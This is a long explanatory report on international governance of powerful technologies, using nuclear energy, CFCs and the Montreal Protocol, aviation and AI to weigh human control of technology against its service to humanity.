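# What global governance of powerful technologies is meant to secure: lessons from nuclear energy, biotechnology, aviation and AI

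## What are these arrangements, and what could they be for?

Global governance of technology is the joint work of states on inventions whose effects cross borders. It consists of treaties, international organisations, technical standards, inspections and established habits. It dates back to at least 1865, when governments founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris because the new lines crossed borders and needed agreement on both sides. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that every major innovation since then has led to calls for new international laws and bodies, as happened with civil aviation, outer space and the internet. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common rules for air transport, dates from 1947. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks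 that nuclear material is not used in weapons, dates from 1957.

The founders of such bodies usually want human beings to decide where a technology goes, and they want the technology to do humanity good. Public statements tend to combine these aims, although an arrangement can achieve one and fail at the other. A recent example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Its signatories want artificial intelligence to stay under "human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026), and they also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise.

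### Why one country's rules may not be enough

If any mid-sized country could afford to make rain to order, it could take rain that would otherwise have fallen across the border. The country downwind could then lose its harvest whatever laws it passed. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, make the same point about AI, that a state's own regulation may fail even on its own territory where products, misuse and accidents all cross borders. The harm need not be physical. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for them.

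Rivalry makes matters worse. Suppose two hostile neighbours must each choose between testing the rain method for five years and using it at once. If both test, each gains 3. If both rush, accidents cancel most of the benefit and each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each country gains more by rushing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). In this prisoners' dilemma, both rush and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested.

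If one number changes, so that two hasty programmes together ruin the region's climate and each country loses 10, rushing is no longer the better choice against a neighbour who rushes. Each country still hopes to be the only one that rushes. Game theorists call this game chicken. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) lists both games among the situations in which purely self-interested states have reason to coordinate. He adds that if a state wants only to get further ahead of its rival, there is no joint gain to divide and common rules cannot help it.

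Commercial rivalry has less visible effects. Scharpf describes governments that compete for investment and tax revenue and so avoid rules that might drive firms to move elsewhere, even when their voters want those rules.

Some problems involve almost no rivalry between countries. Trains, telegraphs and aircraft need matching equipment and procedures on both sides of a border, and a country that uses different ones mostly hurts itself. Ho and colleagues add that conflicting national regulations can slow down a useful technology, since developers may not want to export to countries whose rules they find unsuitable.

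Unequal access is a different kind of problem. A technology could be safe, standardised and free of any arms race, and still not reach most of the world. Ho and colleagues observe that many of the societies that could gain most from AI lack the computing power, internet service or training to use it, and that its makers may not design it for their needs. A rule against harm does not help these societies, because nobody has injured them.

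### From shared reports to shared ownership

In political science, a regime is the set of treaties, bodies, rules and habits by which states jointly govern one subject. The standard definition, Krasner's, has four parts: principles (beliefs about what is true and right), norms (general rights and duties), rules (specific commands and prohibitions) and procedures for making decisions. In a regime for rain, the principle might be that weather belongs to everyone, the norm that no state may dry out another, the rule a yearly limit on each station, and the procedure a vote on next year's limit. A new limit would be a change within the regime, but giving up the idea that weather belongs to everyone would be a change of regime, even if the same officials stayed in office. A one-off bargain is not a regime in Krasner's sense, because a regime requires states to forgo some short-term advantage in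 the expectation that others will do likewise later.

Few subjects are governed by a single regime. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the more usual arrangement, a "regime complex" of overlapping bodies with different members and no one in overall charge. Such a complex adapts quickly, but it leaves gaps and lets a dissatisfied government turn to whichever forum it likes best.

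There are many ways to sort the tools these bodies use. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, finds seven models of institution. The shorter list below orders the tools by how much they restrict a state's freedom, from least to most.

- Scientific assessment pools what experts know and leaves governments free to ignore it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, reports on the climate and takes no position on what countries should do.
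- Voluntary norms describe good conduct and attach no penalty, as in the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which the UN's cultural agency UNESCO issued in 1997.
- Technical standards spell out how to build or run something. ICAO's standards for air transport are the usual example.
- Licensing and export control make an activity or a sale depend on official permission. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands use export controls to keep certain AI chips and chip-making machines from China.
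- Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or data, that a party keeps its promises. The IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it, are the best-known case.
- Joint ownership puts the technology itself into common hands, as diplomats proposed after the Second World War with an Atomic Development Authority.

The ladder ranks these arrangements by how intrusive they are, and a stricter tool is not always a better one. Export control fits the ladder awkwardly because the states that impose it may give up little freedom themselves while restricting others who never agreed to it.

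Benefit-sharing is separate from the ladder. It is a duty to pass on part of a technology's gains, as products, money or know-how, and it can be as weak as a promise or as firm as a contract. A table by Ho and colleagues, which matches functions to goals, suggests that the work of controlling a technology overlaps little with the work of sharing it. They judge that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips help manage rivalry between states but do nothing to spread a useful technology. Giving people access does spread it, but only "maybe" eases the rivalry. These are expert opinions about institutions that mostly do not exist yet, and they leave open the possibility that a share in the benefits might persuade states to accept the controls.

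The tool a problem needs depends partly on who is harmed when a country breaks its promise. In trade, a country that faces a forbidden barrier is harmed directly and can bring a claim, so members of the World Trade Organization largely police one another. In disarmament, every state has an interest in all the others keeping their word, and *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* attributes the importance of independent inspection in disarmament treaties to that collective interest. In the prisoners' dilemma above, verification lets a cautious country stay cautious, because without it each side has to consider that the other may have secretly abandoned caution.

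Inspection is hardest when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Inspectors can count machines, but they cannot see how the owner intends to use them in future. Röhrlich disputes the idea that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which is often contrasted with the lack of one in AI. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where the line ran, and that long political, legal and technical bargaining produced the line itself. Dual use also makes it harder to share a technology's benefits while controlling its dangers, since useful know-how may also be dangerous.

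### Two aims

A technology's trajectory consists of which forms of it people build, how fast, who builds them and for what uses. People control that trajectory when they can choose, slow, stop or reverse it through institutions. A technology serves humanity when it leaves people in general better off and its benefits and risks are fairly spread.

Control is a capacity that can go unused for decades, whereas service is a result and may come about even if nobody planned it. Four imaginary treaties for the rain method show how the two combine.

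*Both.* All states license rain stations through a common body, inspectors can close a station, and regions in drought get rain first. When chemists find a poison building up in the runoff, the members vote for a moratorium (an agreed halt), and the stations stop within a month. Harvests have risen in both poor and rich countries.

An arrangement can provide *control without service*. For example, five states might own every rainmaking station, inspect one another rigorously, and be able to switch the whole system off within a day, but use it to water their own export crops while the countries downwind dry out. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would also be control without service if people went on starving in droughts that rainmaking could safely have ended.

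*Service without control.* The treaty fixes a common design for the equipment and pays for stations in poor countries. Anyone may build a station, and the treaty gives no one the power to order others to stop. The method happens to be harmless, and hunger falls nearly everywhere. If the runoff had been poisonous, no one could have shut the stations down.

In this case, the arrangement achieves neither aim. It has a secretariat, a yearly conference and a well-worded declaration, but states build the technology in secret, firms sell it to anyone who pays, and the poorest farmers lose their rain to richer neighbours.

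Real cases are matters of degree, and whether governments can steer a technology at all is open to dispute. But the distinction has respected precedents. Scharpf draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people" to argue that people may owe obedience to a law either because it expresses their own will or because it serves their common interest. He also sees that the two can conflict. If everyone affected must consent, everyone has a say, but quite possibly nothing gets done. Negotiations among nearly two hundred governments face this difficulty.

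The comparison with Scharpf is inexact in one respect, because he asks what makes a democracy legitimate, whereas a dictatorship or a cartel could also have control of a trajectory as defined here. "Human control" is therefore a very vague term unless we specify which humans have it.

It could mean all people, but there is no institution in which everyone votes, and Scharpf doubts that majority rule can be legitimate among people who don't see themselves as a "we". It could mean all states, which gives seats to governments but not to their opponents. Or a few powerful states could hold it, as in the second rain treaty. Röhrlich reads nuclear history as showing that writing the rules for a technology is always also a bid for leadership in it.

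Firms are the remaining candidate, and they may already hold most of the control where they build the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports an objection to the Finnish and Norwegian call from Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, who said society was losing control of the companies, not of a technology. In his view, enforcing existing law would do more than a treaty, and sooner. Mixed forms also exist, such as the yearly conference of the International Labour Organization, to which each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate.

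The word "humanity" needs the same treatment. A technology can raise average incomes even if all the gains go to countries that were already rich, and people disagree about whether a fair regime has to do anything about that. Krasner describes such a dispute over world trade rules that gave poor countries special terms. Industrial countries regarded these terms as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while spokesmen for the poorer countries held that redistribution should be the basic norm.

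The interests of people alive now can also conflict with those of future generations. If the runoff from the rain stations takes eighty years to become dangerous, a moratorium today takes food from people now alive to protect people not yet born. Future generations have no delegation at the conference, and the treaty's negotiators must decide how much weight to give their interests.

### How to judge an arrangement

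A fair judgement of a real regime starts with what its founders said it was for, because they accepted that standard themselves. But Young, in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, warns that founders may also have unstated goals quite different from those in the treaty. President Eisenhower, for example, presented his 1953 proposal for an atomic agency as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich argues that it was also an attempt to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks and to shift public attention from military to peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

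Arrangements also differ in *what they could enforce*. ICAO's members can suspend a state's voting rights, and they are all expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. The International Maritime Organization, its counterpart for shipping, audits states too but has almost no means of enforcement. This difference may matter a great deal. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties, ran a statistical analysis of the 82 better ones, and concluded that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. They found no such link for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures.

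This is strong evidence against unenforced promises, but the review counted only quantitative studies, and Poirier and Hoffman allow that some treaties may lack good studies rather than good effects. This problem is worst for treaties against rare catastrophes, because when they succeed there is no event to count. Young, writing about environmental regimes, puts less weight on punishment. He finds that making an agreement legally binding does not by itself improve compliance, and that the lack of a world government matters little where nobody has a reason to cheat. Both findings can hold, since a pact between racing rivals probably needs penalties even if a telegraph agreement can do without them.

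*What changed because of it* is the hardest to establish. Young separates three stages: a regime produces regulations and offices, then changes how people behave, and finally helps to solve the problem. Many regimes do not reach the last stage. In one set of 37 environmental cases he cites, half changed behaviour and only 35 per cent played a significant part in solving the problem.

He also gives a formula for effectiveness, E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR), where AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the best result the parties could have reached together. Suppose rain stations would kill 100 people a year without a treaty and 20 under the best possible treaty, and that they kill 40 under the actual one. Then E is (40 − 100) / (20 − 100), or 0.75. The figure of 100 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe a world without the treaty.

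A sceptic will say that these arrangements have almost no effect of their own. The political scientist Susan Strange argued, in the collection that Krasner introduces, that regimes merely hide the power and interests that drive events, and that they collapse when power or interests shift. One way to test her claim is to look for cases where a strong state had both the means and the motive to break a rule but kept it.

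The last question is *who gained*. Young notes that many assessors now consider fairness as well as whether a regime solved its problem, and he counts a feeling of fairness among the things that keep members complying where nobody can compel them. A treaty may benefit the governments that sign it more than the people it is meant to help. Hoffman's team found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because a repressive government can gain diplomatic credit by signing a treaty and faces hardly any consequences if it then ignores it.

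## Can governments steer a technology, and would steering make it serve people?

Judging a regime by what it changed assumes that governments can alter the course of a technology. Technological determinism is the view that they mostly cannot. According to its strong form, inventions follow one another along their own path, and laws, customs and working lives adjust to them. Hardly anyone defends that form outright, and scholars use the label mostly to dismiss each other's work. According to the weaker forms, which are harder to dismiss, people make many choices, but the combined result will still be one that nobody intended.

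### The case that technology escapes choice

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), prefers the term "technological drift". Inventors, firms and buyers each make decisions for narrow reasons, and those decisions combine to produce effects that none of them foresaw. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied Skolt Sámi reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own because snowmobiles let them do the annual round-up in one go. They gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer used to people, and the animals became wild again. The herds then shrank, possibly because the mechanised round-ups put too much strain on pregnant females. The snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, so many families had to sell their animals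 and leave herding. Within a few years, a highly equal society had become divided into rich and poor.

The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not the changes that followed. Winner thinks this pattern undermines a common picture of democracy, in which people notice their interests, organise and bargain. People often find out that a new technology will hurt them only after it has done so. By then they can ask for little except compensation, a kind of politics Winner calls "barndoor closure".

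Winner also has a subtler worry, which he calls "reverse adaptation". People adjust their ends to suit the means they have, according to the definition Mars Hill Audio quotes from his book. For example, a ministry that built power stations because the country needed electricity might later look for new uses for electricity because it has the stations. Winner therefore wants to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", in a passage that the essay *Reframing Technocracy* discusses. He suspects that an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail whoever is in office.

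The snowmobile story shows that the Skolts did not choose the outcome, but not whether they could have. If they had known what would happen to the herds, they might have agreed to keep up the winter herding. Winner points out that unforeseen consequences are much older than modern machinery, and quotes Solon of Athens's warning that nobody can tell how an action will end. Drift alone also doesn't explain why so many different societies end up with the same technologies.

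In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition determines which technologies spread. A society may reject a technology for religious, aesthetic or moral reasons, but if the technology brings wealth or military strength, neighbours that adopt it will grow stronger. Eventually they will conquer the society, outcompete it or frighten it into copying them. Dafoe calls this "military-economic adaptationism".

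Japan's rulers, for example, let gun-making dwindle during two centuries of internal peace and near-isolation, although historians disagree about how much it declined. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about two generations Japan had a modern army and navy.

Dafoe's argument still allows many smaller choices. Competition may determine whether a great power has railways, but not the track gauge, ticket prices or who owns the line. His claim concerns the long run and technologies that confer a large advantage, so it barely applies to a technology that doesn't affect a country's strength. Competition can also make a technology worse. Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, describes a trade-off between safety and performance that gets sharper when speed matters. He cites the Chernobyl reactor type, whose designers seem to have put efficiency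 ahead of safety.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that would remain even without rivals. While a technology is young, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Audley Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, around 1930 as a safety measure, because unlike earlier refrigerants these gases neither burned nor poisoned anyone. Chemists worked out only in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, and by then a large industry was putting them into refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

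Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended building technologies so that mistakes are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, such as keeping alternatives available, preventing a technology from becoming entrenched, and choosing designs that tolerate error. A system of many small units, for example, leaves more room to change course than one with a few very large plants. But each of these methods takes extra money or effort at the start, and a competitor may skip it.

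### Technologies that people shaped or refused

Sociologists have argued against determinism by studying how particular objects got their form. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who founded the approach called the social construction of technology, studied the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual design had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, but for most women and older riders the danger was a drawback. Engineers tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle won. Which design was better depended on whose needs counted, so the bicycle's history was not one of steady progress towards a better machine.

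Early household refrigerators ran on either gas or electricity. The gas models were silent and had few moving parts, but they largely lost out in America. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that this was because companies such as General Electric had far more money to develop and advertise the electric kind. The outcome was chosen, but mainly by a few large firms. *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) makes a relevant criticism of Pinch and Bijker's school, which is that it has concentrated on what individuals and groups do and has contributed little on how the wider structure of society influences technology.

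The bicycle and the refrigerator show that people may think an outcome was inevitable when others were possible, though they do not really refute Dafoe, since neither decided a war. Taylor Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control, because citizens who hold it see no point in deliberating.

Evidence that states have turned down something powerful would be a better answer to Dafoe. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, often when many people thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but he warns that many need much more investigation. Some may not involve restraint. For example, the electric car lost to the petrol car in the early twentieth century,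 perhaps more because of its poor batteries than because of any cultural preference.

Nuclear weapons are the case with the highest stakes. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Michael Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that dozens of countries have had the ability to build or acquire them, but only ten ever did, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

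The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test, looking for cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because the harm would fall mainly on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, such as by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The list puts the value that countries have passed up at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of this century. That number depends on guesses about climate damage and about how well an untried method would work, but even if it is ten times too high, governments have so far resisted a large temptation. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on two more case studies, of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers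 deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

These cases weaken the claim that whatever can be built will be built, but they don't show that governments can refrain indefinitely. A state that has refrained for fifty years could change its policy next year. The cases also differ in when governments refused. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading. Few countries have the wealth, skills and legal order that innovation requires, and countries that flout international rules tend not to attract innovation. Once a technology exists, others can copy the design and can see that it works. If that is right, Collingridge's dilemma is even harder to resolve, because a technology is easiest to stop before anyone has seen what it does.

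### An illustration: a race with an inspector

A hypothetical example shows what an agreement between rivals has to achieve. Two states each decide once whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to each government.

| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
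| **State A builds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is the same prisoners' dilemma as in the rain example, but with a larger reward for cheating. Building is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other state does (it yields 5 rather than 3 if the other state doesn't build, and 1 rather than 0 if it does). Both states therefore build and get 1 each. The example is also a simplified version of Dafoe's argument.

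Now suppose the two states admit inspectors. If one state builds alone, the inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and penalties then cut its payoff from 5 to 1. A lone builder can expect

5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*.

Honesty is worth 3 and cheating is worth 5 − 4*p*, so holding back can last only if *p* is greater than one half. Cheating is worth 4 when *p* is 0.25, but only 2 when *p* is 0.75, and then neither state has a reason to break a bargain that the other is keeping.

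Inspections can deter cheating without being perfect, but only if the penalty is large enough. If discovery only cut the cheat's payoff from 5 to 3, cheating would be no worse than honesty even if detection were certain. This seems consistent with the review by Hoffman's team, which found that enforcement was the only feature of treaties that seemed to help.

Even with inspections, both states may still build. If A expects B to build, A gets 1 by building too and 0 by holding back, whatever the value of *p*, because the inspectors only punish a state that builds alone. Both building is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course on its own. Inspections add a good equilibrium but don't remove the bad one, so which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

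We can calculate how much trust they need. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back, and let *p* be 0.75. Holding back is worth 3*q* to A, and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is more than one half. Even with perfect inspection, *q* would have to be more than one third, so a state that is nearly sure its rival will build would still do better to build.

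To get rid of the bad equilibrium, someone has to improve the position of the state that holds back while its rival builds. If allies promised to protect that state, raising its payoff from 0 to 2, holding back would be its better choice even if its rival builds. Trager recommends such security guarantees for states that agree to do without autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator.

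Trager is pessimistic about getting that far. By December 2021 governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations for eight years, and they could barely agree on ten more days of talks. He expects some states to refuse intrusive monitoring, as the Soviet Union did when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. As a general rule, he says, arms control does not happen when it limits "the power of the powerful". In the example, a government that values building at 5 and also expects to win the race has little reason to let inspectors in.

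### How states steered away from CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best evidence that many governments acting together can steer an established technology. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to it intact, break apart in the sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later, in the Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

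A country that stayed outside the treaty and kept making CFCs would still benefit from the protected ozone layer, and could sell cheap refrigerators to countries that had given CFCs up. To counter this, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later to stop selling CFCs to them, and the restrictions extended to products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, because of these restrictions, a country did better by joining than by staying out once enough others had joined.

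Still, no government wanted to go first. The treaty would therefore take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This meant a government could sign without fear of being the only one to restrain itself.

Substitutes made the agreement to phase out CFCs much cheaper. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had long resisted regulation. But DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements. In 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Historians disagree about whether the substitutes did more to bring about the treaty or the other way around. Each probably encouraged the other, since firms had little reason to develop a more expensive gas until they expected governments to ban CFCs.

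Poorer countries reasonably objected that they had done little of the damage, and that the protocol would close off the cheap way to refrigerate food just as their citizens began to afford it. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until members agreed in London in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. The fund started with 160 million dollars for three years, and members promised 80 million more if China and India joined, which both did. The fund has since received more than four billion dollars. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee.

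The London meeting also turned the halving into a complete phase-out, and later meetings brought the dates forward. Members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries, and it binds even those who voted against it. Collingridge would have approved, because the governments of 1987 didn't need to know how bad the damage was or what the substitutes would cost. They could correct their decision as they found out.

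Governments have had to correct the Montreal Protocol more than once. Many of the first substitutes for CFCs also harmed the ozone layer, though less, and the next ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase those down too.

The treaty's results are unusually easy to measure. The United Nations Environment Programme reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. Young's formula also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, which is missing in most uses of the formula. Here one exists, because Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA ran a simulation in 2009 and found that two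 thirds of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2065. If actual losses by then are close to zero, and zero is the best possible result, the treaty scores nearly 1.

That score probably overstates the Montreal Protocol's benefit. Newman's team assumed that CFC production would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year, but several countries had already begun to restrict CFCs on their own, and more would surely have followed as cancer cases rose. Still, even half the damage the team projected would have been a disaster.

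Some producers did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, and other teams later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The cheating took years to notice, but scientists could detect it by measuring the air, without foreign inspectors having to enter a factory.

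The protocol met both standards set out at the start of this report, control and service. Governments chose to abandon a technology and did so. People everywhere benefited, and those least able to pay for the change received help. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

However, the circumstances were favourable, because CFCs had close substitutes and few makers, and no army needed more of them than its enemy had. The case shows that governments can sometimes control an entrenched technology, but it is much weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, which is about technologies that make states rich or strong.

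### Would more control be enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for much more control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back.

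His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones happen to require rare materials that are hard to produce, but in this world a person could make one at home by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, somebody would want to destroy a city, and cities would soon be uninhabitable. No treaty between governments would be enough, because the danger would come from private individuals.

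Bostrom thinks three features of the world leave us exposed to such a discovery. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, they have no reliable way to settle problems with each other, and human motives vary so widely that a few people will always want to do terrible things. If such inventions are there to be discovered, he argues, we would survive them only with extremely effective preventive policing, effective global governance, or both, depending on the invention. He sketches a version of this policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects something suspicious.

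Bostrom doesn't claim to know that there is a black ball, and he says plainly that such a system would be dangerous. His argument is conditional and depends mainly on how likely a cheap and devastating technology is. The historical record can't settle that, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not have survived to discuss it. The argument also depends on whether narrower measures would be enough. A government can sometimes restrict one scarce ingredient or one kind of machine without monitoring everyone at home, and inventors can work on the defence before the attack. Bostrom recommends changing the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come first, though he doubts that this can always work.

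If he is right, humanity may not survive without control of the technology, but that does not mean control is enough to make technology serve people. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the belief that better machines eventually make everyone better off, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". On that view, a more productive firm hires more people and so bids up wages. They reply that this happens only if the new machines make workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. A machine that simply replaces people can raise output without raising wages.

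Their main evidence is historical. In the first decades of the British industrial revolution, textile output soared while real wages hardly rose, and people worked longer hours in worse conditions. Wages began to rise substantially only towards the middle of the nineteenth century, as railways and new industries created different kinds of work and, over the following decades, workers won the right to organise and to vote. In the United States, the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, made the South's planters rich and gave them reason to extend slavery westwards. Economists still argue over the British wage figures, and some give more weight to war, population growth and food prices than to power, but these objections have less force against the cotton gin example.

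Acemoglu and Johnson think that societies have redirected technology before and could do so again, with taxes, subsidies, competition law and stronger unions. But they deny that steering technology helps people in general when only a few control its direction. A monk's chronicle from Bury St Edmunds describes a small medieval example, in which an abbot used his control over milling to protect his abbey's mills. In 1191 a clergyman named Herbert built a windmill on his own land and argued that nobody should be denied the free use of the wind. Abbot Samson, whose abbey owned the local mills, was furious at the competition and ordered the windmill destroyed. Herbert had it pulled down before the abbot's men arrived.

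Genus and Stirling find a much milder version in European research policy. They say officials treat innovation as good in general, start from whatever established interests are already developing, and then look for problems it might solve. Few begin with a problem and ask which technology would suit it best. They complain that the fashionable language of "responsible innovation" can become a way of deciding how to carry out a plan without asking whether it is the right one.

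Bostrom's remedy requires somebody to have enough power to stop anyone anywhere, but Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence suggests that people with such power tend to keep the gains. The two arguments are in tension, though one can accept both, since a catastrophe would also hurt the poor. Anyone who wants global control still has to explain who will oversee the people exercising it, and "all states" is an unsatisfying answer when many of those states are dictatorships.

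The economist Bryan Caplan presses this point in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He notes that totalitarian regimes have seldom fallen to revolts. They fell because they lost wars or because their own leaders lost faith in the system, often after seeing that freer neighbours were richer. A world government would have no neighbours, so if it turned tyrannical, no outside army could defeat it and no richer country could make its leaders doubt the system. He therefore counts moves towards world government as a danger in themselves, and better surveillance as another. A treaty on one technology, such as the Montreal Protocol, is a long way from a world government. Bostrom's cameras would come much closer, because they would have to watch everyone to catch a bomber who could be anyone.

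Control can also do harm without any tyrant, by blocking useful work. The people a missing invention would have helped rarely complain, because they don't know who they are. If AI Impacts' figure for geoengineering is even roughly right, caution about it may do enormous harm, and the poorest people in the hottest countries might suffer most of it. Declining to speed up a vaccine trial by infecting willing volunteers may lead to more deaths during a pandemic. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors only slightly safer and so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. All three judgements are open to dispute, and a single disaster could reverse any of them.

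The ozone negotiators faced a small version of this problem because people with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs to propel the medicine. The treaty let governments apply to exempt essential uses, so patients kept their inhalers for years after the general ban, until manufacturers had replacements ready.

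## Why did the plans for international ownership of aviation and atomic energy fail?

The Montreal Protocol left the chemical factories with their owners and changed what they could make. Two earlier schemes, one for aircraft and one for atomic energy, were more drastic because they would have taken the technology from national control and given it to an international body. The historian Waqar Zaidi traces both in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021). The British and American campaigners he studies wanted more than safety. According to Zaidi, they expected international airlines to bind the world together through trade, and they thought that bombers, and later even atomic bombs, could keep the peace if the right organisation held them.

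### Bombers and airliners

German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, and many people expected the next war to be far worse. Bombers of the early 1930s were nearly as fast as fighters, and without radar, defenders could seldom locate them in time. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Trager quotes him as concluding that a country could save itself only by killing more women and children, more quickly, than its enemy did. This fear was exaggerated. In 1937 British planners thought German bombing might kill 600,000 people in two months, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War.

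A ban on bombers would not have been enough, because airliners were also built to carry heavy loads over long distances and could do much of what bombers did. The German Junkers 52, for example, carried airline passengers in peacetime and dropped bombs in the Spanish Civil War. If every country had scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners would have had the advantage at the start of the next war. This worried France in particular. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, but Germany had built up one of the largest airlines in Europe.

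At the disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932, France therefore proposed to deal with civil and military aircraft together. Its war minister, André Tardieu, suggested putting large civil aircraft under an international service. Only the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, would have the heaviest bombers. States could keep medium-sized ones if they promised to lend them to the League when it needed to stop an aggressor.

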